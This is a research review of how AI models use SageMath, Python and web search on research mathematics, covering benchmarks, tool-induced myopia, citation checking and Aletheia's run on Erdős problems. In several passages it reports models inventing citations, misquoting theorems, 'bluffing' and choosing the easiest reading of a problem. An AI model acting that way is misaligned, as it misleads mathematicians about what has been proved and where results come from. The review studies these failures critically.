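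The difference in call counts does not prove that searching is a bad strategy, because a model can stop once it has found an answer but will keep trying if it hasn't, so hard problems lead to longer runs. Agents made 9.1 calls per problem in group theory and 4.4 in probability, where almost every model solved eight of the nine problems. The prompt also advises agents to prefer targeted verification over broad computation, and strong models may follow this advice more closely. GPT-5.5 did search when that was useful, as in the permutation problem.

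Weak models also wasted many calls on faulty code. The most common errors were type errors (786 cases), which usually meant the code gave SageMath the wrong kind of mathematical object. Another 664 errors came from names the interpreter did not recognise, typically because the model tried to reuse a variable from an earlier call. Opus 4.7 and Fugu-Ultra never made this mistake, while Kimi made it 122 times. A harness that kept variables between calls would prevent most of these errors, so the setup may partly explain Kimi's small gain. Grok 4.3 repeatedly wrote whole programs on one line, which caused 248 of the 336 syntax errors in the study.

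Some code was valid but too slow. Sonnet 5 exceeded the 45-second limit on 41% of its calls, mostly because it tried to enumerate too many cases. After a failed call, its next call succeeded only 16% of the time, since it tended to retry variants of the same calculation. GPT-5.5's next call succeeded 77% of the time. Snopov and Magai regard this ability to recover from failed calls as one of the main differences between effective and ineffective agents. But Opus 4.8 recovered only 38% of the time and still had the second-best score, and Sonnet 5 gained as many points from tools as GPT-5.5.

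### Longer runs and different instructions

Fugu-Ultra used 4.5 times as many tokens with tools as without, the smallest increase of any model. Qwen used 99 times as many, up from about 2,300 tokens per problem to 230,000. SageMath accounted for 4% of the time Qwen spent on a problem, and reasoning took up nearly all the rest. Qwen's 27.8-point gain could therefore come largely from thinking for much longer.

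The other models partly fit this explanation. Qwen, DeepSeek V3.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash had the largest increases in tokens, from 54-fold to 99-fold, and gained 18.3 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the other twelve. But those three also had low scores without tools, so the comparison can't separate the effect of extra tokens from that of extra room to improve.

Snopov and Magai conclude that the token budget is not the bottleneck, because MiniMax used 16 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and solved far fewer problems. This comparison shows that extra tokens don't make up for the difference between the two models, but it doesn't show what MiniMax or Qwen would have scored with the same number of tokens and no SageMath.

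The agents also received a different prompt, which requires them to support each claim with a successful SageMath call or an explicit theoretical reason before they submit. This requirement could improve answers even without software. Snopov and Magai acknowledge that SageMath, the documentation service, the prompt and the budget all changed together, and that one can't attribute the gains to computer algebra alone. The documentation service was probably a minor factor for most models, since 11 of the 15 used it at most ten times over all 133 problems. Running the same loop and prompt with a dummy tool would help to separate the other factors.

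On easy problems, tools mostly increased token use. Without tools, there were 15 problems that all 15 models solved, and Qwen used an average of 2,300 tokens on each. With tools, there were 30 such problems, and Qwen averaged 131,000 tokens on each while GPT-5.5 averaged about 20,000. Snopov and Magai suggest trying a cheap model without tools first when a problem looks easy.

The average gain would also be smaller on a less selective set of problems. The test for whether SageMath might help removed 81 of the 300 problems with checkable answers. If tools made no difference on those 81, and the other 219 resembled the ones in the study, the average gain over all 300 would be about 7 points instead of 9.7. The gain for research in general is unknown, because most theorems were never turned into questions.

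### The problems that nobody solved

Every model failed on eleven of the problems in both conditions. Snopov and Magai think these require deep theoretical insight that computation can't supply. Some may instead have a wrong reference answer or a badly worded question, since language models wrote the questions and shortened the background material. When Zhang, Petrui and colleagues checked RealMath's questions by hand, they rejected about 6%, but did not verify that the theorems in the source papers were correct.

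Another four problems were solved only without tools. Snopov and Magai say the agent loop destroyed solutions that pure reasoning had produced. That may be right, but with one run per condition, one lucky answer from one model is enough to put a problem in this group. Ten problems in the study had exactly one correct answer in 30 attempts. Rerunning the four problems several times would show whether tools make them harder to solve.

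One problem that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved without tools was to count the groups with certain geometric properties. The answer is 0, which the model justified by citing a classification theorem from memory. Zero is easy to guess, and the grading did not cover the explanation.

### A formula for twisted torus knots

GPT-5.5's work on a knot problem shows in more detail how an agent can get from small cases to a general formula. The problem, from *Hyperbolic knots with arbitrarily large torsion order in knot Floer homology* (Himeno and Teragaito, 2024), concerns a family of knots K with two parameters, p and k. Each starts as a knot that winds around a doughnut p times in one direction and kp + 1 times in the other, and then two neighbouring strands get an extra full twist.

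Knot Floer homology assigns an algebraic object to each knot. Some elements of this object become zero when multiplied by a variable U enough times. The torsion order, Ord(K), is the smallest number of multiplications that turns all of these elements into zero. A second torsion order, Ord′(K), is defined the same way in a related version of the theory. The problem is to find a formula for each in terms of p. SageMath has no command that computes either order.

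GPT-5.5 therefore computed something simpler, the Alexander polynomial, which SageMath can calculate from a description of the knot as a braid. For p = 3 and k = 1 the polynomial is 1 − t + t³ − t⁴ + t⁵ − t⁷ + t⁸, and the gaps between successive exponents are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1. For a class called L-space knots, these gaps are known to determine the whole knot Floer complex, from which one calculates the homology.

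The agent's first program for extracting the gaps failed with a type error, which the agent corrected. For p from 2 to 6, the largest gaps were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. These values suggested the formula Ord(K) = p − 1.

To find the second torsion order, the agent built a matrix whose entries were powers of U, with the gaps as exponents. It used SageMath to reduce the matrix to its diagonal Smith normal form and read off the largest exponent on the diagonal. For p from 4 to 8, the results were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which match (p − 2)/2 rounded down.

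All of these calculations used k = 1. The agent repeated them for k = 2 and 3 with p from 3 to 6 and got the same values. For larger p, SageMath ran out of time or crashed. GPT-5.5 submitted both formulas, and both are correct.

At that point it had evidence from about fifteen knots in an infinite family, but it had not shown that the gaps follow the same pattern for every p and k, or that the largest exponent on the diagonal always matches the formula. Himeno and Teragaito prove both formulas in general. They first show that every knot in the family is an L-space knot and derive its Alexander polynomial for all p and k. This gives the complete list of gaps, the largest of which is p − 1 when p is at least 3. They then work out how the complex splits into simple pieces and calculate both torsion orders from the lengths of those pieces.

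The question also contained hints that a mathematician exploring the problem would not have had. The phrase "in terms of p" implied that k doesn't matter, and the question included the fact that the second formula starts at p = 4. GPT-5.5 still did real mathematical work in choosing what to compute and recognising the patterns, but it knew in advance that simple patterns existed.

*PatternMiner* (2026) describes a later system that has to come up with its own conjectures. Its agents generate data with software such as SageMath, train small models on the data to find patterns, and then search for counterexamples. When they find one, they revise the conjecture and repeat the process. They can also attempt a proof at any stage.

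A numerical answer can be correct without being proved. One problem asks how long a small body takes to travel from one of two orbiting masses to the other. The source paper used software that tracks every rounding error to prove that the time lies between 2.42710599795 and 2.42710599796. GPT-5.5 used ordinary numerical integration with a correction near each mass and got 2.42710599795514, which lies inside the proven interval, but its calculation gave no guaranteed bound on the error.

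### Answers already in print

Himeno and Teragaito's paper, dated 31 December 2024, states both formulas in its first theorem, and GPT-5.5 may have been trained on it. The models in the SageMath study may also have been trained on the papers behind the other problems. RealMath's mathematics questions come from papers that appeared between May and September 2022 or between December 2024 and March 2025, and the models are from late 2025 and 2026.

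Zhang, Petrui and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in three older models by comparing their performance on papers from before and after each model's training data ended. The models did better on the newer papers, which they could not have seen. This is evidence against memorisation in those models, but it can't rule it out in later models that may have trained on both sets of papers.

Memorisation could raise or lower the measured effect of SageMath. A model that remembers a theorem perfectly will answer correctly with or without SageMath, so the tool can't improve its score. A model that only half remembers a formula might get it wrong without tools, but use SageMath to test a few versions and pick the right one. That gain would be real, but it would depend on the answer already being in the literature.

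Newer problems would reduce this uncertainty. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes ArXivMath, a benchmark that takes its questions each month from the previous month's papers. Filters remove questions that a model might answer from earlier knowledge, and people review the rest. Repeating the SageMath comparison on such questions, with models trained before the papers appeared, would show how much of the gain remains when the model can't have seen the answer.

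## PyMath: more right answers, weaker arguments

A code interpreter can help a model reach the right answer but make its argument worse. IMProofBench could not test this because it had no graded proofs from the same models without tools. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, compared the written reasoning of seven models with and without an interpreter. They report that code raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the tool-free versions won up to 41.5% more often when another model compared the reasoning. These figures come from different models, and the two models that gained the most accuracy did not lose the reasoning comparison.

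Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the problem tool-induced myopia, in which a model with a code interpreter narrows its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute. It may list cases instead of proving a claim, skip a derivation, or treat a pattern in the output as a general law. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the derivation. The definition assumes that the code runs correctly, so the mistake is in what the model concludes from the output.

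### Problems where code helps but is not enough

The PyMath benchmark draws on 3,472 competition problems from four existing collections. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues kept the 1,679 problems for which GPT-5 judged that Python would help but would not be enough on its own. They used 1,000 for testing and the rest for a training experiment.

Two authors also classified 40 random problems by hand. Both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the problems it had marked as suitable, so perhaps a quarter of PyMath doesn't clearly fit the description.

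The models decided when to run code, using their own developers' interpreters. Three scores measure their reasoning, but only on solutions with the right final answer. For the win rate, GPT-5 reads a solution from each version of a model, in random order, and rates the errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation. The solution with the lower average error score wins.

The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks, again as judged by GPT-5. This measure can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route. The third score comes from a process reward model, which rates individual steps but can fail to detect a missing step.

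### Which models gained and which lost

| Model | Right answers without code | Right answers with code | Wins without code | Wins with code | Problems on which it ran code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 25.9% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 73.7% |
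| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.8% |

The 19.3-point gain is for o4-mini, whose solutions with code won slightly more often than those without. The 41.5% figure is for GPT-4.1-mini and is a relative difference, since 58.6 is about 41.5% higher than 41.4. The absolute difference is 17.2 points. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell slightly with code. Claude Opus 4 gained 12.5 points of accuracy, and the judge clearly preferred its solutions with code. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average.

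The other two scores fit the claim of weaker reasoning better. The miss rate rose for every model, from 46.2% to 48.8% on average, and the process reward model's score fell for six of the seven. GPT-5 is the clearest case. With code, it got more answers right but lost the comparison of reasoning, and its miss rate on the reference steps rose from 38.8% to 43.8%. The measures conflict for Claude Opus 4, since the process reward model's score fell from 77.9% to 57.8% but GPT-5 preferred the solutions with code.

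GPT-4.1-mini's result is hard to attribute to running code, because the model ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. Even if the tool-free solution won every time the other version ran code, and half the time otherwise, it would win 16.4% + 83.6%/2 = 58.2% of comparisons, slightly less than the reported 58.6%. Unless the model ran code more often on the compared problems, something else must have contributed. It could be chance, since at most 287 problems had two right answers to compare, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The mere offer of a tool may also change how a model writes. In the school arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, a dummy calculator hurt the same model's performance.

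Comparing only right answers also leaves out the problems that only the version with code solved, because they have no correct tool-free solution to compare. With code, o4-mini solved 193 more of the 1,000 problems than without it, and the win rate doesn't measure whether those extra answers came with good arguments.

### A minimum found by sampling

One of the paper's examples asks for the minimum of

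S = a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4),

where a, b, c and d are non-negative and add up to 4.

The model with code first set three of the numbers to zero, which gives S = 1, and then set all four to 1, which gives 0.8. Using the interpreter, it found a smaller value numerically, 2/3 at a = b = 2 and c = d = 0. In a second call, it tried other patterns and random samples, and none gave less than 2/3. It concluded that 2/3 is the minimum.

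The answer is right, but the samples don't rule out a smaller value at some untested choice. A proof needs a lower bound that holds for every choice. One way to get it starts from the inequality 1/(b³ + 4) ≥ 1/4 − b/12, which rearranges to b(b − 2)²(b + 1) ≥ 0 and so holds for every non-negative b. Multiplying by a, treating the other three terms in the same way and adding them up gives

S ≥ (a + b + c + d)/4 − (ab + bc + cd + da)/12 = 1 − (a + c)(b + d)/12.

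The factors a + c and b + d add up to 4, so their product is at most 4, and S is at least 2/3.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues contrast this with the same model's tool-free solution, which looks for critical points inside the region and then checks the boundary. The plan is sound, but in the shortened version they print, the model identifies only the symmetric critical point and doesn't rule out others. This solution also has a gap, then, though it is closer to a proof than the one that used tools.

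In another example, code fixed an error but the argument remained incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Without code, it assumed that the two largest numbers form the third pair, and found only the set from 6 to 11. A Python search then found two more sets, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model's final answer included no proof that there are no others, only a statement that the search "strongly suggests" this.

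A short argument would have turned this search into a proof. Let n be the smallest number in the set. The sum of two products is at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). For n greater than 6, the first expression is larger than the second, so there is no solution. The program can check all the remaining cases, n = 1 to 6.

### More tool calls and different errors

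Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped solutions by number of tool calls (0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more). For most models, solutions with more calls lost to the tool-free version more often, had more missing steps and received lower scores from the process reward model. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which contained few solutions.

They take this as evidence that heavier reliance on code makes reasoning worse. But harder problems probably lead to more calls, as in the SageMath study, and also make good arguments harder to write. The length and structure of the code had little correlation with the miss rate, so complicated programs are an unlikely cause, but the difficulty of the problems could still explain the result. A better test would vary the number of calls allowed on the same problems.

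The number of calls also doesn't show what they were for. In one example from *Beyond Accuracy*, Qwen3-235B-Thinking uses Python to check its own reasoning, as strong models often seemed to do with SageMath.

Such a check does not harm a complete argument, but in another example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), access to Python led the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to an inefficient and incorrect solution to a competition problem.

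Among problems that both versions answered correctly, logic errors became more common with code for all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points, and unsupported assumptions became more common for six. Calculation errors fell by 10.3 points for Claude Opus 4 and 5.3 for GPT-4.1, but rose slightly for three other models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that errors of strategy also increased in nearly all cases, but in their figures these errors rose slightly for four models and fell for three, including by 9 points for Claude.

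To check whether the scores identify myopia, two authors read 70 solutions, ten from each model. They chose those with the highest miss rates among solutions that had a right answer, had lost to the tool-free solution and contained an error according to the process reward model. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). This is weak evidence of how common myopia is overall, because they chose the most suspicious solutions and did not audit tool-free solutions in the same way.

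### Training a model to rely less on code

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. With this sentence, GPT-4.1's solutions beat its ordinary solutions with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, which removed most of the gain from code.

The second remedy was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of solutions to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. GPT-4.1 then created the rejected ones by rewriting passages of those solutions so they skipped reasoning and relied on the program's output. Both solutions in a pair had the right final answer, so the training rewarded the style of argument and not the answer.

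| GPT-4.1 | Right answers | Missing steps | Process reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 24.6% | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| With code | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% |
| With code and added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| With code and training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons with the ordinary version that had code. It also missed fewer reference steps than even the tool-free version. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems out of 1,000, which could easily be chance, and its process reward score got worse. Some of the improvement may be in wording. The instructions for writing rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "a straightforward numerical check shows", so the model could have learned to avoid them without proving any more than before.

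### Models as judges of reasoning

Apart from the audit, all the evidence on reasoning comes from other models' judgments. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested models as judges on school and competition problems. They took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning, for instance by removing an essential step, but kept the right answer. GPT-5, the judge in the PyMath study, gave full marks to 48.4% of the damaged solutions. Newer models did better, though Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to 16.6%.

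Missing steps were especially hard to notice. The process reward models that Sun and colleagues tested caught at most 49% of solutions with a missing step, and human graders did little better than chance on those solutions. Missing steps are the main symptom of myopia, so PyMath's scores may understate the myopia.

A judge could also err in the other direction, by marking a solution down because it mentions code. Choosing the better of two solutions is a different task from grading one, so the error rates don't carry over directly. A more convincing test would have mathematicians grade a random sample of the pairs without knowing which version produced each solution.

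### Newer models and research problems

No one appears to have replicated the PyMath study on models from 2026 or on research problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026, but it covers the same seven models, the newest of which is GPT-5. Models have since improved a great deal. Jiang and colleagues report that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed seven of ten research-level problems in a test with human referees.

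Competition problems may also exaggerate the effect. Many have small cases that a program can search, and a model without code might reproduce the steps of a published solution from memory, which would lower its miss rate.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied a related weakness in newer models. They gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly altered the numbers that the code interpreter returned. On average, the models gave the altered result as their answer in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases where they could solve the problem without the tool. The rates ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. The models were much less likely to accept the same wrong output when it came from the user. However, trusting a calculator is usually sensible, and these problems required no proof.

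The closest evidence from research mathematics is the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of number theory problems that ran in July and August 2026. Entrants, most of them probably using AI, submitted written proofs, usually with supporting code. On the eight problems with known solutions, human reviewers judged the written proof correct in 6% of submissions that relied on numerical checks, 52% of those with symbolic computation, and 38% of those with formal verification (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026, *Ramanujan Challenge Results*).

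The low rate for numerical checks is consistent with people often using them in place of an argument. It doesn't show that running the checks made the proofs worse, because people who already had a proof could verify it symbolically, while those without one may have had only numbers to submit. The entrants also chose their own tools and often submitted several solutions. The 17 submissions without code had the highest rate of correct proofs, but 15 of them came from two people.

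## Aletheia: web search, false citations and problems already solved

The experiments so far leave the effect of web search largely open. GPT-5's gain from search on IMProofBench may have been luck, and it concerned final answers, not citations. Google DeepMind has reported more about search from its work on Aletheia, a mathematics agent it built in late 2025. With search, the model cited invented papers much less often, but only after the developers had trained it to use search, and it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In December 2025 Aletheia attempted 700 of Erdős's problems that a website listed as open. Thirteen of its answers were correct and addressed the intended question, but nine of those problems already had a solution or something very close to one.

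### A generator, a verifier and a reviser

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in a loop with three parts. The generator writes a solution, the verifier looks for mistakes, and the reviser fixes them. The loop repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its limit on attempts. All three parts use the same Gemini base model and write ordinary mathematical prose, with no proof checker. The agent can call Google Search, open web pages and run Python.

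A separate verifier helps because a model often recognises a flaw in a finished text that it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because training encourages the model to bluff, or because its own long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. The loop is useful even without tools: on 30 olympiad-level proof problems, Aletheia scored 93% without them, more than Gemini Deep Think, the model it builds on, scored with any amount of computation the researchers tried.

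Aletheia can also give up on a problem, which the models on IMProofBench almost never did. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of its answers were correct.

The verifier still approves many wrong proofs. In the Erdős run it approved 212 answers, and human graders found fundamental errors in 137 of the 200 they could classify. Aletheia did better with newer base models on the ten First Proof problems, which mathematicians took from their own unpublished work. Two runs in February 2026 produced 12 answers, and a majority of the experts judged nine correct. Both the base models and the problems had changed, so the two results don't show how much the verifier itself improved.

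### What search and Python changed

Without tools, the base model often invented citations and, less often, made calculation mistakes. Internet access alone was not enough to fix the citations. Fictitious titles and authors became much rarer only after the developers trained the model extensively to use tools. Feng and colleagues give one example of a false citation from a model without search and another from a model with this training.

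The model without search had to prove or disprove that the pretzel knot P(−3, 5, 13) has infinite order in the smooth concordance group. This knot has three columns of twisted strands, with 3, 5 and 13 crossings, and the minus sign means the first column twists the other way. Infinite order means that, however many copies of the knot one ties in a row, the result never bounds a smooth disc in a four-dimensional ball. The model relied on Theorem 3.1 of a 2013 paper that does not exist. It attributed the paper to C. Livingston and S. Naik, who are real knot theorists, and supplied a journal, volume and page numbers.

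The trained model's question came from Erdős. It concerns the divisors of a number n, listed in increasing order, and how many neighbouring pairs have no common factor other than 1. For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and there are three such pairs. Erdős asked whether the number of pairs, divided by the number of different primes that divide n, grows without limit for almost all n.

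The model cited a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos. The paper supposedly shows that, for almost all n, every prime factor after some fixed position is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The paper exists, but Feng and colleagues could not find the result in it.

The claim is also false, so a better reference would not have corrected the proof. Numbers often have three consecutive prime factors, such as 5, 7 and 11, where the largest is smaller than the product of the other two. A typical very large number has enough prime factors for such a triple to appear after any fixed position in the list of its prime factors.

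Feng and colleagues give no error rates for their findings on tools, so "much rarer" could mean a fall by half or by 99%. They also describe no controlled comparison. Training for tool use may have made the model more careful about citations in general, and search would then explain only part of the improvement.

Python improved calculation only marginally. Feng and colleagues infer that Gemini already calculates well and that further gains may need more specialised software. In other studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained little from SageMath, while Gemini 3 Pro gained clearly more from IMProofBench's full set of tools. Those results are for final answers, though, whereas Feng and colleagues were looking at mistakes inside written solutions.

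### How to check a citation

QED, an open-source system for proving research theorems, has a separate step for citations. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, require the agent that writes a proof to state every outside theorem exactly, say where it appears, and show that its conditions hold. Another agent then checks five things:

- The link to the source works.
- The title and authors match.
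- The theorem is at the stated place.
- The wording agrees with the source.
- The proof meets all of the theorem's conditions.

An and colleagues added this step because a "high percentage" of the citations that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced in research proofs had errors. They give no figure, and the errors they count range from dead links to fabricated theorems.

They also tested the system on two probability problems with parts of it removed. Without the required format, some attempts misstated a theorem and so used it invalidly. Without the citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appears only in unpublished research notes. That theorem may well be true, so the fault was more in relying on an unpublished source than in the mathematics. Two problems are too few to show how often such faults occur.

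The best evidence for QED's reliability concerns its whole verifier, which also checks the problem statement and every step of the argument. Using GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. As many as about 16% of the proofs it accepts could still be wrong, since at that rate it would get all 17 right about one time in twenty. An and colleagues don't say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

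A citation checker must also be able to read the source. QED's comparison with the source should catch a substitution like the one Rethlas made when it cited a free survey instead of a copyrighted book. But a rule requiring exact quotations still gives an agent a reason to cite sources it can open instead of the ones it needs.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) used a much weaker check. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, wrote eight proofs for three of the First Proof questions. A program extracted 22 citations and searched for each on the preprint site arXiv. It accepted a citation if one author's surname appeared in the top three results or if at least half of the title words matched. It accepted 16 and left six unresolved, and none was confirmed to be invented.

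This test is too lenient to show that the 16 citations were right. It accepted a reference to "J. H. Ravenel", a mathematician whose initials are D. C., and it matched a number theory citation to a paper on gravitational waves because of a shared surname. It might also have accepted the invented knot theory paper, since its supposed authors are real. It would accept Galambos's paper whenever the search found it, because the program doesn't check for the theorem.

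All eight proofs were wrong or incomplete anyway. One question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution on random fields in three dimensions. The problem is to decide whether shifting every field by a fixed smooth function gives an equivalent distribution, meaning one that assigns probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. In one run the model asserted that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler distribution, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false, and the model reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. The model cited no source, so a citation checker could not have caught the error.

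One of the two researchers manually checked the eight proofs and found that each had at least one essential claim without support. An automatic check searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and used a second model to judge the matches. It found such claims in four of the eight proofs. It mostly missed cases where the model applied a real theorem, or a familiar manipulation, in a setting where it doesn't hold.

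The table compares what the two citation checks can catch in principle.

| Fault | Example | Surname or title match | QED's five checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | Knot theory paper | Sometimes | Yes |
| The paper lacks the result | Galambos | No | Yes |
| The result's conditions don't hold | Ballot theorem applied to a tie | No | Yes |
| The claim has no citation | Φ⁴₃ measure | No | No |

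QED leaves the last kind of fault to its step-by-step check of the argument. The table also helps explain why Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, who looked only for papers that don't exist, confirmed no false citations, while An and colleagues, who counted every kind of mismatch, found many. The two studies also used different models and problems.

### What "open" means

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website that collects Erdős's problems and marks each one as open or solved. By the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open. "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one, so a problem marked open may already have been solved.

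That October, an OpenAI executive announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Many readers took this to mean that the model had solved the problems itself. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about, and the executive deleted the post.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described the work more carefully the next month in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved, and notable partial results on ten others. The announcement had presented these literature search results as if GPT-5 had proved them. The search was still useful, because mathematicians had spent time on Erdős problems that turned out to have known solutions.

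### The run on 700 problems

Aletheia's developers ran it on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in early December 2025. They wanted to record the failures too, since public reports of AI solutions tend to cover only the successes. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full count.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| No answer approved by the verifier | 488 |
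| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Most of the correct answers therefore solved the wrong problem, usually because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning. Aletheia had not received the website's conventions, and Feng and colleagues note elsewhere that it tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer. In other cases the website or Erdős had left out a condition. A proof checker would not catch either kind of mistake.

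Reading older papers sometimes helps. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but his wording there was flawed. He had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Szemerédi. Aletheia had already produced a correct and non-trivial solution to the flawed version when outside experts pointed out the flaw.

The 13 remaining answers fall into four categories. The count changed between the first version of the Erdős study (January 2026) and the Aletheia paper (March).

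| Kind of answer | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 | 2 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but an earlier one exists | 3 | 4 |
| Aletheia found a published solution | 5 | 5 |

By the March count, Aletheia gave new and correct answers to four of the 700 problems, or 0.6%, and two of those were partial. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. They think most highly of the solution to problem 1051, which shows that a certain infinite sum is irrational if its terms shrink fast enough. Mathematicians later generalised this result with help from Aletheia and Deep Think, and wrote a paper on it.

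Feng and colleagues conclude that many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Results on harder problems are consistent with this. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026 and that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the one Aletheia uses, solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem, though the test also required a proof in Lean.

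### Where search made a difference

A comparison by Feng and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of what search contributed to the 13 answers. They gave the same problems to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model but lacked Aletheia's loop. It solved eight of them, using about twice as much computation per problem. The comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had already solved.

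Deep Think failed on four of the five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution, but on only one of the other eight. If its five failures had been randomly distributed among the 13 problems, the chance of at least four being in that group of five would have been about 3%. Deep Think being unable to search the web would explain this pattern well. However, the Aletheia paper doesn't say whether it could do so in this comparison, and 13 problems are very few.

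Even the successful answers contained false citations. In its answer to problem 1105, Aletheia correctly identified a paper that solves part of the problem, but invented publication details for the paper, which was still unpublished.

The answer to problem 652 contains a misquoted theorem, but its argument is still sound. The problem concerns n points in the plane, sorted by how many different distances each has to the other points. For large n, the k-th point can have as few as about α_k√n distances. The question is whether α_k grows without limit as k grows.

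Aletheia's proof takes the first k points and draws circles centered on each of them, one for each distinct distance from that point to the others. There are fewer than kα_k√n circles, and each of the remaining n − k points lies on at least k of them. A theorem by Pach and Sharir limits how often n points can lie on a given number of curves. For circles, the main term is the number of points to the power 3/5 times the number of circles to the power 4/5, which here is n(kα_k)^(4/5). This term must be at least about nk, so α_k grows at least as fast as k^(1/4).

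Aletheia cited this theorem from a 1992 paper, but Feng and colleagues could find no such result there. Aletheia also gave both exponents as 2/3, which is right for straight lines. With those exponents, the same calculation would give growth of at least k^(1/2), which the theorem for circles doesn't justify. Erdős asked only whether α_k grows without limit, and the answer is yes with either pair of exponents. If he had asked how fast α_k grows, the false citation would have produced an unproved bound.

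### When a late search changes the result

Finding a single paper with a solution shows that a problem was already solved. If a literature search finds none, the problem may still have been solved in a paper the search missed. Feng and colleagues therefore call their count of new results an upper bound.

They had good reason to be cautious, because their count of new solutions fell from nine to five by January and to four by March. The earlier reductions came from problems with the literature, not from errors in the proofs. The last one removed was the partial solution to problem 935, which the January version had already described as well known to experts. Searching for earlier solutions and working out the intended meaning of each problem took more work than checking the proofs.

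Problem 1089 shows why this search is so hard. The problem is to find how many points in d-dimensional space are needed to guarantee n different distances, and how that number grows with d. A remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answers it, but they seem not to have known that Erdős had posed the problem. Nobody searching for Erdős's question would easily find that remark.

Aletheia's logs show that it never opened the 1981 paper, though the paper's sequel appears in them many times. Feng and colleagues suspect "subconscious plagiarism", their term for a model reproducing an argument from its training data without identifying or citing the source. The logs can't rule this out because they record which pages the agent opened, but not what the model learned in training.

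Problem 397 had been in print since 1980. It asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m), are equal to other such products when all the values of m are different. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. The first is

C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

The small factors multiply to 1,400 on the left and 5,544 on the right, and C(100, 50) is exactly 5,544/1,400 = 3.96 times C(98, 49), so the two sides are equal. The general identity takes only a few lines to check, so its correctness was not in doubt.

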